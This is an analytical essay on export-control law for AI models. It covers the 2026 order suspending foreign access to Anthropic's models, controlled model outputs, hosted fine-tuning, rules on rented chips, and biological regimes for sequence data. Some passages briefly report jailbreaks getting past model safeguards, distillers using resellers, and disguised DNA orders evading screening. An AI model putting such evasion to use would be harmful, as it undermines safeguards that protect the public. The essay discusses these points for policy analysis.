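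The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes Legion, the customer that sued, as a start-up. Anthropic had far more money at stake but negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may do better by negotiating too. That is probably sound advice for one company that wants its product back, but if every developer negotiates, the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

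Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on its arguments. Spencer Fane represented Legion, which may have influenced the firm's criticism of the order. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary system of pre-release testing that President Trump set up on 2 June. An order that no court has upheld can still influence companies, particularly when it comes with a threat of prosecution and 90 minutes to decide.

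### Reactions abroad

Official reactions from allied governments were milder than those of politicians. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that the order further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In France, candidates and party leaders from the far right to the far left treated the order as proof of dependence. Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a "kill switch", a phrase that spread quickly.

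Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, doubts that the United States was aiming at Europe. The models became unavailable in Chicago as well as Lyon, and officials had reportedly wanted them off for everyone. No American statute let officials order that quickly. Export law let them act quickly, but it concerns foreigners, so the order had to as well. American encryption controls in the 1990s also restricted foreign buyers while leaving Americans free to use strong encryption at home. This convincingly explains the order's form. Governments that depend on these models still have reason to worry, because the next order might leave American users alone.

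A user's nationality was also a poor guide to the danger they posed. Christakis points out that the order covered a French engineer defending a hospital's network but not an American cybercriminal. Axios reports that losing the models set back allies' cyber defences. The order, as quoted, made no exception for allied governments, not even for Britain, whose AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards.

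Foreign developers saw a commercial opening. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model soon afterwards, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three a response to the order. The advertising may well have been, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day.

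The allies complained that a model disappeared without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, and a guarantee could include notice. The exporting state might promise to warn its partners before it orders a provider to withdraw a service, and to let hospitals and power companies keep using it for a few weeks under supervision. In an emergency, the state would want to act first and explain afterwards, so the promise would need an exception. Frequent use of that exception would weaken the guarantee.

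An importing state can require consent before a foreign model is offered as a service, even without a treaty. China already requires providers to pass a security assessment and file with a regulator before they offer a language model to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 filings by the end of 2025. Consent has to cover the service as a whole because a ministry could not approve each prompt.

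### Knowing who the user is

Anthropic ended access to two models worldwide within hours. No government could end access to weights that people had already downloaded. Customers kept the answers they had saved and any student models they had trained on them, but nobody could query Fable 5 any longer. The government depended on a company within its jurisdiction that was willing to comply. A similar order could not have stopped Moonshot from serving the same customers from China.

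Anthropic could not end access only for the users Lutnick had specified. It had never needed to know its users' nationalities, and under the 2009 opinion cloud providers did not have to ask. An IP address roughly shows where a user is and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. Sorting users by location would misclassify both a Canadian student in Boston and an American on holiday in Toronto.

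Checking passports would work better, but it takes time, and many Americans don't have one. The checks would also make errors. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign persons, and a check sorts 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would lock out 400,000 Americans and let in 600,000 foreign persons, and every session those 600,000 opened might be an unlicensed export. Civil penalties under American export law do not require intent, so a cautious company would turn the model off, as Anthropic did.

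Providers also cannot directly identify many of their users. Anthropic could see Legion's account but could not directly tell which employee was using it, or from which country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. A regime that relied on such checks would lead thousands of companies to keep records of their users' nationality. It would still miss anyone who used a colleague's account or went through a reseller, as the Chinese distillers did.

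The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations. Once a power company was on the list, its Indian and Canadian engineers could use Mythos 5 like the rest of its staff, and Anthropic did not have to ask who they were. The company became responsible for its staff, who already had contracts, logins and managers. Reddie worries more generally that governing AI by use turns private firms into gatekeepers for strategic technology. A published list with reasons for each decision would at least show excluded firms why they were left out.

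A list cannot work for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but such a model may not need one. Anthropic had already divided its customers sensibly by offering the guarded version to everyone and the less guarded version to a few chosen defenders. A licence requirement could follow the same division. It would apply when a provider gives a customer abroad access to dangerous abilities that the public version blocks, and the provider would know each of those customers by name. For the public version, the government would set a standard for the safeguards and test them before release, for American and foreign users alike. If someone then found a serious jailbreak, the provider could block the affected requests, or suspend the model for everyone if necessary, without first working out each user's nationality.

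## Controlled answers, hosted fine-tuning and rented computing power

A single answer from an AI company's model may give a foreign customer information that export law controls. The company may also fine-tune a model to the customer's order and run it on its own servers, or rent the customer chips to train a model that the company never sees. None of these services gives the customer a copy of the company's weights, so a rule about weights would not cover any of them.

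### Answers as controlled technology

The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. This definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that an AI model's answer can therefore be controlled technology, just as an engineer's drawing can. It reaches the same conclusion about "technical data" on weapons, which is controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military goods.

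Suppose an engineer in Pune asks an American company's AI model how a five-axis milling machine works. The company can send the answer without a licence because it repeats what textbooks contain. The engineer then asks how to cancel out the effects of heat, so that the machine becomes accurate enough to fall under American export controls. If the model works out a method that nobody has published, the company may need a licence to send that answer to the same user.

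A lawyer would have to ask whether the answer contains information necessary for a controlled item, whether that information has already been published, and who is receiving the answer and where. Under this theory, control works "on a transaction-by-transaction basis", as Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) puts it. Just Security notes that the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be unlawful to send to a Russian in Russia.

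The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, tested whether models give controlled answers. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items its arms rules cover. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone copy the method. The tests therefore show that models can give controlled answers, but not how often they do or how useful those answers are.

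The exclusion for published information will cover many answers, because developers train models largely on public text. Just Security argues that it won't cover all of them, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, and because a reply to one person is not publication. The first reason is stronger when the model produces a new calculation than when it summarizes public papers, since a librarian could gather the same papers for a foreign reader without disclosing anything secret.

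If an answer does need a licence, Just Security argues that the exporter is most defensibly the company that runs the model, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards the model has. The company could be liable for civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. This view is in some tension with BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud provider does not export the results of its customer's computations. But that customer supplied its own program and data, whereas an AI customer pays for what the provider's model can work out.

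This theory supports filtering answers much better than it supports barring users. The engineer in Pune breaks no rule by opening an account, and most of the answers he gets are harmless. The Harvard Law Review points out that the June order against Anthropic identified no controlled answers. It adds that answers the model has not yet written look like the "potential access" that BIS says is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks that fear of dangerous answers could justify a ban on all foreigners only if the provider's filters did not work.

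Filters sometimes fail, however. Suppose a model gives foreign users 200 million answers a day, of which 200 contain controlled information. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks one harmless answer in a thousand would let 10 through and block about 200,000 harmless ones. Barring foreign users would stop all 200 if nobody got round the ban, but would also withhold all 199,999,800 harmless answers. The filter is plainly better for most subjects. For a few, such as nerve agents, ten answers a day might be too many, and the provider should set the filter to block far more.

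Real filters may do worse than this against a determined attacker. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past safeguards more than 70 per cent of the time. A filter also cannot detect whether a user is lying about where he lives, or easily determine whether an answer has already been published. Just Security therefore recommends strict standards for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already do. A provider that runs a tested filter and reports its failures should not face the same penalty as one that runs no filter. Current law has no such rule, and neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI answers at the time of Just Security's analysis.

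A developer's own staff may see more controlled answers than its customers, because they use models before the safeguards are in place. A test of whether a new model can help make a chemical weapon could release controlled information to the person running it. Defence contractors and universities already manage this risk with technology control plans, which log access, screen staff and restrict who can open sensitive systems. An AI company knows who its foreign researchers are, so it can do the same without excluding all of them.

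### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Suppose a shipbuilder in Busan uploads 50,000 repair reports to an American AI company. The company's program fine-tunes a closed model on them and stores the result, perhaps as a small adapter, on a server in Virginia. The shipbuilder gets an address where it can send prompts. It now has a model that nobody else has, but it cannot copy it or run it elsewhere.

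Under BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted programs, the American company has exported no software. But it has done more than answer questions, because it has used its own equipment and methods to make something for a foreign customer.

The training data may need a licence even if the custom model does not. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset may count as technical data if it reflects the performance of listed weapons, whatever its file type. The shipbuilder exports nothing from the United States by uploading its reports there, but an American missile maker that sent its test results to a fine-tuning service in Ireland would be exporting them. If the service then let foreign users query the model, its answers might reveal the results again.

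The November 2026 rule on rented chips indirectly covers a few cases of hosted fine-tuning. BIS says it applies when a data centre gives remote access to a customer who is training, helping to train or supplying models for a Chinese company. This could include a firm in Singapore that rents chips to fine-tune models for a manufacturer in Shenzhen. But the rule starts at the equivalent of 758 Nvidia H100 chips, and fine-tuning often takes far fewer. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s to fine-tune their mathematics model, about 2 per cent of the threshold.

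It would make more sense to regulate hosted fine-tuning through the provider, which controls every stage. The provider can read the training examples and refuse the job, but a customer can disguise harmful examples, so the provider should also test the finished model before the customer can use it. If the model has a dangerous ability that the public version lacks or blocks, the provider should need a licence to offer it abroad.

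### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A customer that rents chips can bring its own code and data, so the owner of the chips may know nothing about the model the customer is training. The rule therefore limits the amount of computing power, whatever model the customer makes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule took effect on 19 November, while the agency was still collecting comments.

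TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each value. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed a total of 12 million TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 574 of AMD's MI325X chips would also exceed that total. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive more than twice that total, 26.9 million TPP, each year without a licence.

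At 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. They could repeat DeepSeek V3's training, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in a little over four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS once planned to control a model's weights. The limit is therefore well below what a leading developer needs today, but high enough not to affect most university projects and small businesses. It also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend counts the same as one that rents them for a year.

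BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Chile to one Chinese company and 400 in Peru to another, with each site providing about 6.3 million TPP. The operator exceeds the limit only if the sites are linked, which brings the total to 12.7 million.

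This leaves a gap for a customer that uses several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators without any of them reaching the limit, unless the company's own software counted as a link between the sites. Training one model on all 3,500 chips would be slow, because they must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model works much better on separate sites, since each site can answer its own users' prompts.

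Whether the seller or the data centre needs the licence depends on when the use begins. If an American company sells servers to the Chilean operator knowing that it will rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the seller needs a licence. If the operator plans to serve only local banks, the seller needs none under this control, but it must warn the operator that a later change could require one. If the operator later takes on the Chinese customer, it must apply for a licence itself, even though the chips have not moved. The EAR already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can bring chips already installed abroad under the rule.

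BIS also expects anyone selling to a data centre to obtain the centre's checks on who owns and controls the companies it serves. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is a heavy demand on a small distributor, but without it an operator could get around the rules by keeping its suppliers uninformed. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, as long as someone reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text or images.

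Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that data centres already providing this much computing power to the listed companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also claims that some of these data centres were already covered by a 2023 rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It now says the rule always included chips whose main remote user was Chinese, meaning one that used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

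The older test and the new one cover different arrangements. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is its main user, but the rented chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit. One that rents 2,000 out of 10,000 is far above the limit but is not the main user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's 2009 advice that rented computing was outside the EAR.

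The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that the new rule narrows the old opinions without overturning them. Under those opinions, an AI company can still let a foreign user run a program hosted on an American server. The rule also leaves out chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A company from Shenzhen could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, but renting 800 in Chile would require one. This difference follows from the rule's basis in export law, but it doesn't fit the aim of denying Chinese companies the computing power.

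### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to regulate remote use directly, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS license and punish remote access to controlled items alongside exports and transfers.

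The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection, such as a cloud service, to reach an item located elsewhere. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The bill text quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* also requires the Commerce Secretary to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The law firm infers that the bill may not cover some cloud services. A version from the previous Congress covered only items on the Commerce Control List and gave the training of certain AI models as an example of a risky use. The 2026 version covers any item under American export jurisdiction, so much more depends on what the Secretary decides.

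The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). In June the bill's sponsor, Lawler, proposed adding the text to a larger bill (Lawler 2026, *Remote Access Security Act*). The text had still not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, but others doubt that BIS had the power to issue all of it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign adversaries train models on American chips through the cloud. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. That would be awkward for BIS in court, though it is not an admission that BIS lacked the power.

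BIS has a good argument for the parts of the rule that apply when someone ships a chip or changes its use. The 2018 statute covers exports and transfers of items, and BIS can say that it is regulating the chip, with the rental as the prohibited use. Its argument is weakest for a data centre that was already serving a Chinese company when the rule came out and continues to do so. Nobody has shipped a chip or changed its use, so the licence seems to be for the service itself. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition this licence would lift. The only stated consequence for a centre without one is that it will "face future export restrictions", which could mean that BIS would stop it from buying more chips.

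The Act would protect the November rule from challenge and let BIS control the 5,000 chips in Virginia if the Secretary found a serious risk. If a model's weights and code count as an item under the EAR, the Act could also cover API access, and would have given the June order a much firmer basis. Even a foreign student in Boston who used a server in Virginia would be accessing an item from another location. Congress should consider the bill as a law about AI models as well as chips, and decide whether one official's finding of risk should be enough to cut off every foreign user.

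### Older controls on help

Export law has long covered some kinds of help as well as objects. Under ITAR, an American company needs approval to provide "defense services" to a foreign person, which include assistance with designing, making, repairing or using a weapon. It needs approval even if it relies only on public information, because the State Department is controlling the assistance itself. The exclusion for published material therefore matters much less here than under the EAR.

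Hosted fine-tuning could fit this definition well. If an American company trained a model on public engineering papers so that a foreign missile maker could design better fins, it would be doing work for a known customer with a military purpose. Renting chips to the missile maker fits less clearly, since the customer does the designing. An automatic answer to a stranger's question about fins is even harder to classify. If such answers counted as defence services, the company might provide thousands a day without any employee knowing. The State Department would need to specify how much intent to help the definition requires, because civil liability under ITAR does not depend on intent.

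The EAR's control on knowing support for weapons programmes and military-intelligence users is narrower. It binds "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. BIS used the same section in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In May 2025 it warned that helping to train an AI model could also need a licence if the provider knew that a company from China or another embargoed country would use the model for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

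This control can cover both rented chips and hosted fine-tuning, even if the chips are in Virginia. It can also cover a series of answers if the provider knows whom it is helping. But it applies only to knowing support, and most providers of automatic services know very little about their customers' purposes. The November rule is easier to enforce because BIS need only show that the seller or operator knew who would use the chips and how many they would use. It also covers more work that is harmless, such as a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays, so BIS will have to separate harmless projects from dangerous ones when companies apply for licences.

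The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 defines export to include sending software or technology outside the EU electronically, and making it available in electronic form to people there. An answer containing listed technology easily fits this definition. If a French company's model told a user in Cairo how to make a listed component, the company would have transmitted the technology, unless the information was already public. It is less clear whether the company also makes the model "available" to the user by letting him query it. An official could argue that it does because the user can use the software, while the company could argue that it doesn't because he never receives it.

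The EU also controls technical assistance, which includes advice, training and other technical services, even when a company provides them electronically. Hosted fine-tuning fits this description much better than renting out a bare server. But the rule covers only assistance related to an item on the EU's control list. The company normally needs authorisation only if its government has told it that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for parts of illegally exported weapons. If the company already knows of such a use, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Assistance that only passes on public information is exempt, so the fine-tune for the missile maker might be exempt from the EU rule if it used only published papers.

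The duty to tell the government would be useful for hosted fine-tuning more generally. A provider often sees something suspicious in a customer's training data, such as hundreds of examples about mixing a toxic chemical, but can't judge it. The provider could pause the job and send the government the customer's name, a description of the data and its own test results. The government would then have time to act before the customer could use the model. Most jobs would go ahead without any official seeing them.

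## How biological regimes treat information without material

States began regulating the movement of biological samples before anyone could replace a sample with data. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. They bought short pieces of DNA by mail order, assembled them and used the result to produce the virus. The sequence has about 7,500 letters, which fit on three printed pages. By 2018 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a sequence nearly thirty times as long, for about $100,000.

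A rule about samples does not cover the file those researchers worked from. Governments have tried several ways to cover such files, but most deal with sharing money or vaccines rather than with danger, which limits what an export-control officer can learn from them.

### Compounds without genes

The Nagoya Protocol, another agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), is about sharing benefits. A company that wants to collect a plant for research must agree with the country that provides it on how to share any profits, and must get that country's consent if the country requires it. These rules apply whether or not the organism is dangerous. Countries adopted the Protocol in October 2010 after six years of negotiation. The Malaysian legal scholar Nijar, in *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources*, complains that a few selected countries wrote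 the final text.

The Convention defines a genetic resource as valuable material that contains functional units of heredity, which in practice means genes. The Protocol also defines a derivative, which CBD's *Article 2. Use of Terms* describes as a "naturally occurring biochemical compound" that results from an organism's genes or metabolism, even if it contains no genes. Snake venom and lavender oil are examples.

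The Nagoya Protocol defines "derivative" but leaves the word out of its article on consent, which mentions only access to genetic resources for their utilisation. Provider countries, most of them developing, point out that the Protocol defines utilisation to include research on a resource's biochemical composition as well as its genes. On their reading, a chemist who studies a snake's venom is utilising the snake and needs consent. User countries reply that someone who buys lavender oil from a wholesaler receives no genes and so has not accessed a genetic resource. The European Commission's guidance takes a middle position, covering research on a compound only if there is a traceable link to someone's access to the organism.

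Suppose a Swiss company collects leaves in Peru, extracts a compound that reduces inflammation, and changes one atom to make it work better as a pill. The company needs Peru's consent for the leaves and, on the wider reading, for research on the natural compound. The altered compound does not occur in nature, so it falls outside the definition of a derivative. Harrison, writing about drug discovery, says it is uncertain whether the Protocol's rights cover human-made variants like this one or inventions further removed from the natural compound.

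If a company collects leaves in Peru, Peru can write a contract that claims a share of the profits from anything the company develops from them. The contract does not bind a rival that reads the formula of a resulting compound in a journal and makes its own version. Similarly, an AI provider's terms of service do not bind someone who buys chat logs from its customers.

Like soybean meal, a derivative under the Nagoya Protocol is closer to an AI model's answer than to a fine-tuned model. If a legislature copied the Protocol's definition into a law on derived models, the law would therefore cover models' answers instead of the derived models.

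### From consent to a shared fund

Digital sequence information, meaning genetic sequences held and sent as data, caused a larger dispute. Some governments argued that the Convention and the Nagoya Protocol apply only to physical material, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Developing countries feared "digital biopiracy", in which foreign companies would profit from a country's plants and microbes without needing a sample. This concern was also about benefits, since nobody claimed that the sequences were dangerous.

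Case-by-case consent would have been extremely hard to run. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that three linked public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan record 34 million downloads a year, and that only 16 per cent of their sequences include a country of origin. Users can download sequences anonymously. A scientist designing an enzyme may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries and use none of them exactly. In 2022 the parties agreed to share the benefits through a common fund instead, and they adopted its terms at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024.

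Under the Cali decision, companies are asked to pay according to their size and industry, so nobody has to trace a sequence to a product. Companies should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue if they exceed two of three limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. These rates are indicative, according to the text published by the CBD. For a company with $2 billion in revenue and $300 million in profit, the payment comes to $3 million based on profit or $2 million based on revenue.

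The listed industries include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to sequence data. A company in one of these industries is not expected to pay if it makes no direct or indirect use of such data. A large company that trained a protein-design model on public sequences would be expected to pay, even if no one could find any particular sequence in the model. The parties thus avoided having to establish what a product was derived from, the problem that makes distilled models so hard to regulate.

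The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 and had received only $10,588 from five small companies by 10 November 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. The first payment was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British company. In June 2026, a London School of Economics study identified 21,690 potential contributors, which could pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate is $929 million, allowing for uneven participation and different levels of use. Large drug companies consider the rates unreasonable, according to *Nicht einmal 10.000 Euro*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Krone. They argue that not every medicine depends on sequence data and that the fund overlaps with existing laws.

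The parties promised in Cali to set size thresholds and contribution rates at their next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026. The president's draft decision there, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, only reaffirms the indicative rates. The meeting confirmed those rates and left other questions about the fund to the 2028 conference in Ecuador, according to *Cop17*, an article in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The draft provides for a working group to develop the scheme in the meantime and to consider whether to charge for particular products and services.

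The draft also supports annual certificates for companies that pay. Companies want these as proof that their payment covers their use of the data, but the parties have not decided what legal effect a certificate would have. The draft leaves national access rules in place, so a company could pay the fund and still face a demand from Brazil, where a 2015 law treats genetic information itself as part of the country's genetic heritage.

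Half the money is meant for developing countries and half for indigenous peoples and local communities. The draft includes a temporary formula for distributing it before the 2028 conference, but the formula applies only once the fund reaches $150 million, about 14,000 times what it has received. Le360's *En Arménie, clôture d’une COP 17 «pas à la hauteur des enjeux»* quotes Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet as saying that by postponing the main decisions, the parties had practically ensured that the fund would stay empty until then.

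Making payment voluntary may be more to blame than the decision to stop tracing sequences. Under an older World Health Organization (WHO) scheme for influenza, manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network together owe $28 million a year. The scheme has collected more than $200 million. Influenza vaccine makers rely on that network for virus samples, whereas anyone can use the sequence databases without paying. A state or company can charge for something much more easily if it can withhold it.

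### Samples and sequences under one annex

On 11 January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine without a sample of the virus. If a treaty had required companies to share vaccines only in return for samples, Moderna could have designed this one without having to share it.

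The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, covers samples and sequences together. It provides for a system for pathogens with pandemic potential but leaves most of the details to an annex. WHO (2025) describes the aim as safe, transparent and accountable access to pathogen materials and sequence information, along with equitable and rapid sharing of vaccines, treatments and tests. The main purpose is to share benefits, though this also protects people's health. The annex is meant to make countries share dangerous viruses faster, whereas an export licence exists to stop some transfers.

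The Agreement already sets out the basic exchange. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO to give it rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and reserve the rest of that share at affordable prices. The definition of what countries would share covers both biological material from a pathogen and sequence information relevant to making health products, so a company could not avoid the scheme by using only the sequence information.

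On 1 May 2026, WHO's member states agreed that they needed more time to negotiate the annex (WHO, 2026). The Assembly then extended the talks until its next regular session, in 2027, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. *Global South Countries Reaffirm Common Purpose to Advance Equity* (Muñoz Téllez, 2026) describes a June meeting where senior representatives of developing countries prepared for another round in July. After that round, the negotiators scheduled an eighth meeting for September, The Microbiologist reports. States cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the Agreement does not yet bind anyone.

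Access to sequences is one of the hardest parts. Many developing countries want users to register and accept terms before they download anything, because a company that takes data anonymously can't be asked for vaccines later. Richer countries and many scientists want open databases, because any obstacle might delay research during an outbreak. GISAID, the database through which laboratories shared millions of coronavirus sequences, takes a middle course by letting users download data free once they identify themselves and agree to conditions. The United States, which hosts one of the three large open databases, left WHO in January 2026, so even a strict annex would not bind it.

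### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group's members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on lists of goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each member then requires export licences for those goods under its own law. Australia convened the group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. The group is not based on a treaty, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

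The lists name viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could harm people, animals or crops. They also cover natural or synthesised genetic elements, such as a stretch of DNA or a complete genome. The lists control any gene specific to a listed virus, but they control a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if it is a significant hazard or could make an organism more capable of causing disease. The difference is sensible because a virus has few genes, while most of a bacterium's thousands of genes do ordinary work such as digesting sugar.

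The group also controls technology, which it defines much as the EAR do. An unpublished method for growing a listed virus in large quantities could need a licence even if the exporter only emailed it. But the group exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim.

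It is unclear how these exemptions apply to research just before publication. By 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier considered the work basic research but applied under protest. He got the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right to require a licence.

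Under US export regulations, by contrast, information counts as published once a researcher submits it to a journal intending to make it public. The same manuscript could therefore need a licence in Rotterdam but not in Wisconsin. After publication, neither government would control the text.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone with the sequence of a dangerous virus still has to turn it into DNA or RNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If part of an order matches, an employee reviews the order, checks who the customer is and why they want it, and may refuse to fill it. This screening can work as a security measure even when the sequence has been on the internet for decades.

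Export law alone would miss many of these purchases. An American company that ships a gene specific to the Ebola virus to a customer in Brazil needs a licence. But anyone may email the published sequence to the same customer, who can then order the gene from a company in São Paulo. That company may not run any check unless Brazilian law or its own policy requires one.

The rules on screening are weak. In 2024 the White House issued a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen their orders. Providers would at first have to check every stretch of 200 letters, and from October 2026 every stretch of 50. The shorter length would make it harder to order a virus in small pieces. The framework did not bind a provider that sold only to private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline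 passed without a new version. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a broader biotechnology law.

Some customers could evade voluntary screening quite easily. In an FBI-approved experiment reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. Making a virus from the pieces takes considerable skill, so the experiment doesn't show that an amateur could have done it.

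AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs missed many such redesigned proteins. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so it could only predict which ones would work.

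Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves. The Australia Group added to its control lists automated machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 letters with few errors, and software for them that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. A government could require manufacturers to build screening into these machines before selling them. Otherwise, as the machines improve, fewer orders will go through a company that can refuse them.

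### Who still holds the only copy

None of these regimes requires a licence to pass on a sequence that is already public. The CBD's parties ask large users for money, the Australia Group exempts the information, and DNA companies check what their customers want to make from it. This suggests that once material has become information, a regime should regulate its use instead of trying to control its transfer.

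The Fouchier case does not fit this rule, because the Dutch government licensed information alone. The licence could have worked because Fouchier had not yet published the methods and knew he had to ask. GISAID is a partial exception. It imposes terms on people who want sequences, but has little control over copies they have downloaded. Brazil's law is a weaker exception than its claim of rights over genetic information suggests, because it mainly regulates research and product sales and is not designed to stop people from sending each other sequences.

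An identifiable holder's ability to refuse to hand something over therefore matters more than whether it is material or information. As long as a holder can still refuse, a licence or consent requirement can cover information. After publication, a state can ask for payment, which has raised $10,588 so far, or look for a later stage at which users need something scarce.

Closed weights are like Fouchier's unpublished manuscript, and published weights are like a sequence in an open database. Data centres could screen the use of published weights as DNA companies screen orders, since the largest models need many chips to run. But a DNA company reads the full sequence a customer orders, while a cloud company often knows only how much computing power its customer is renting. Many smaller models also run on an ordinary computer. Screening at data centres would therefore cover only customers who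 need a lot of hardware, and operators would have to learn more about what they are running.

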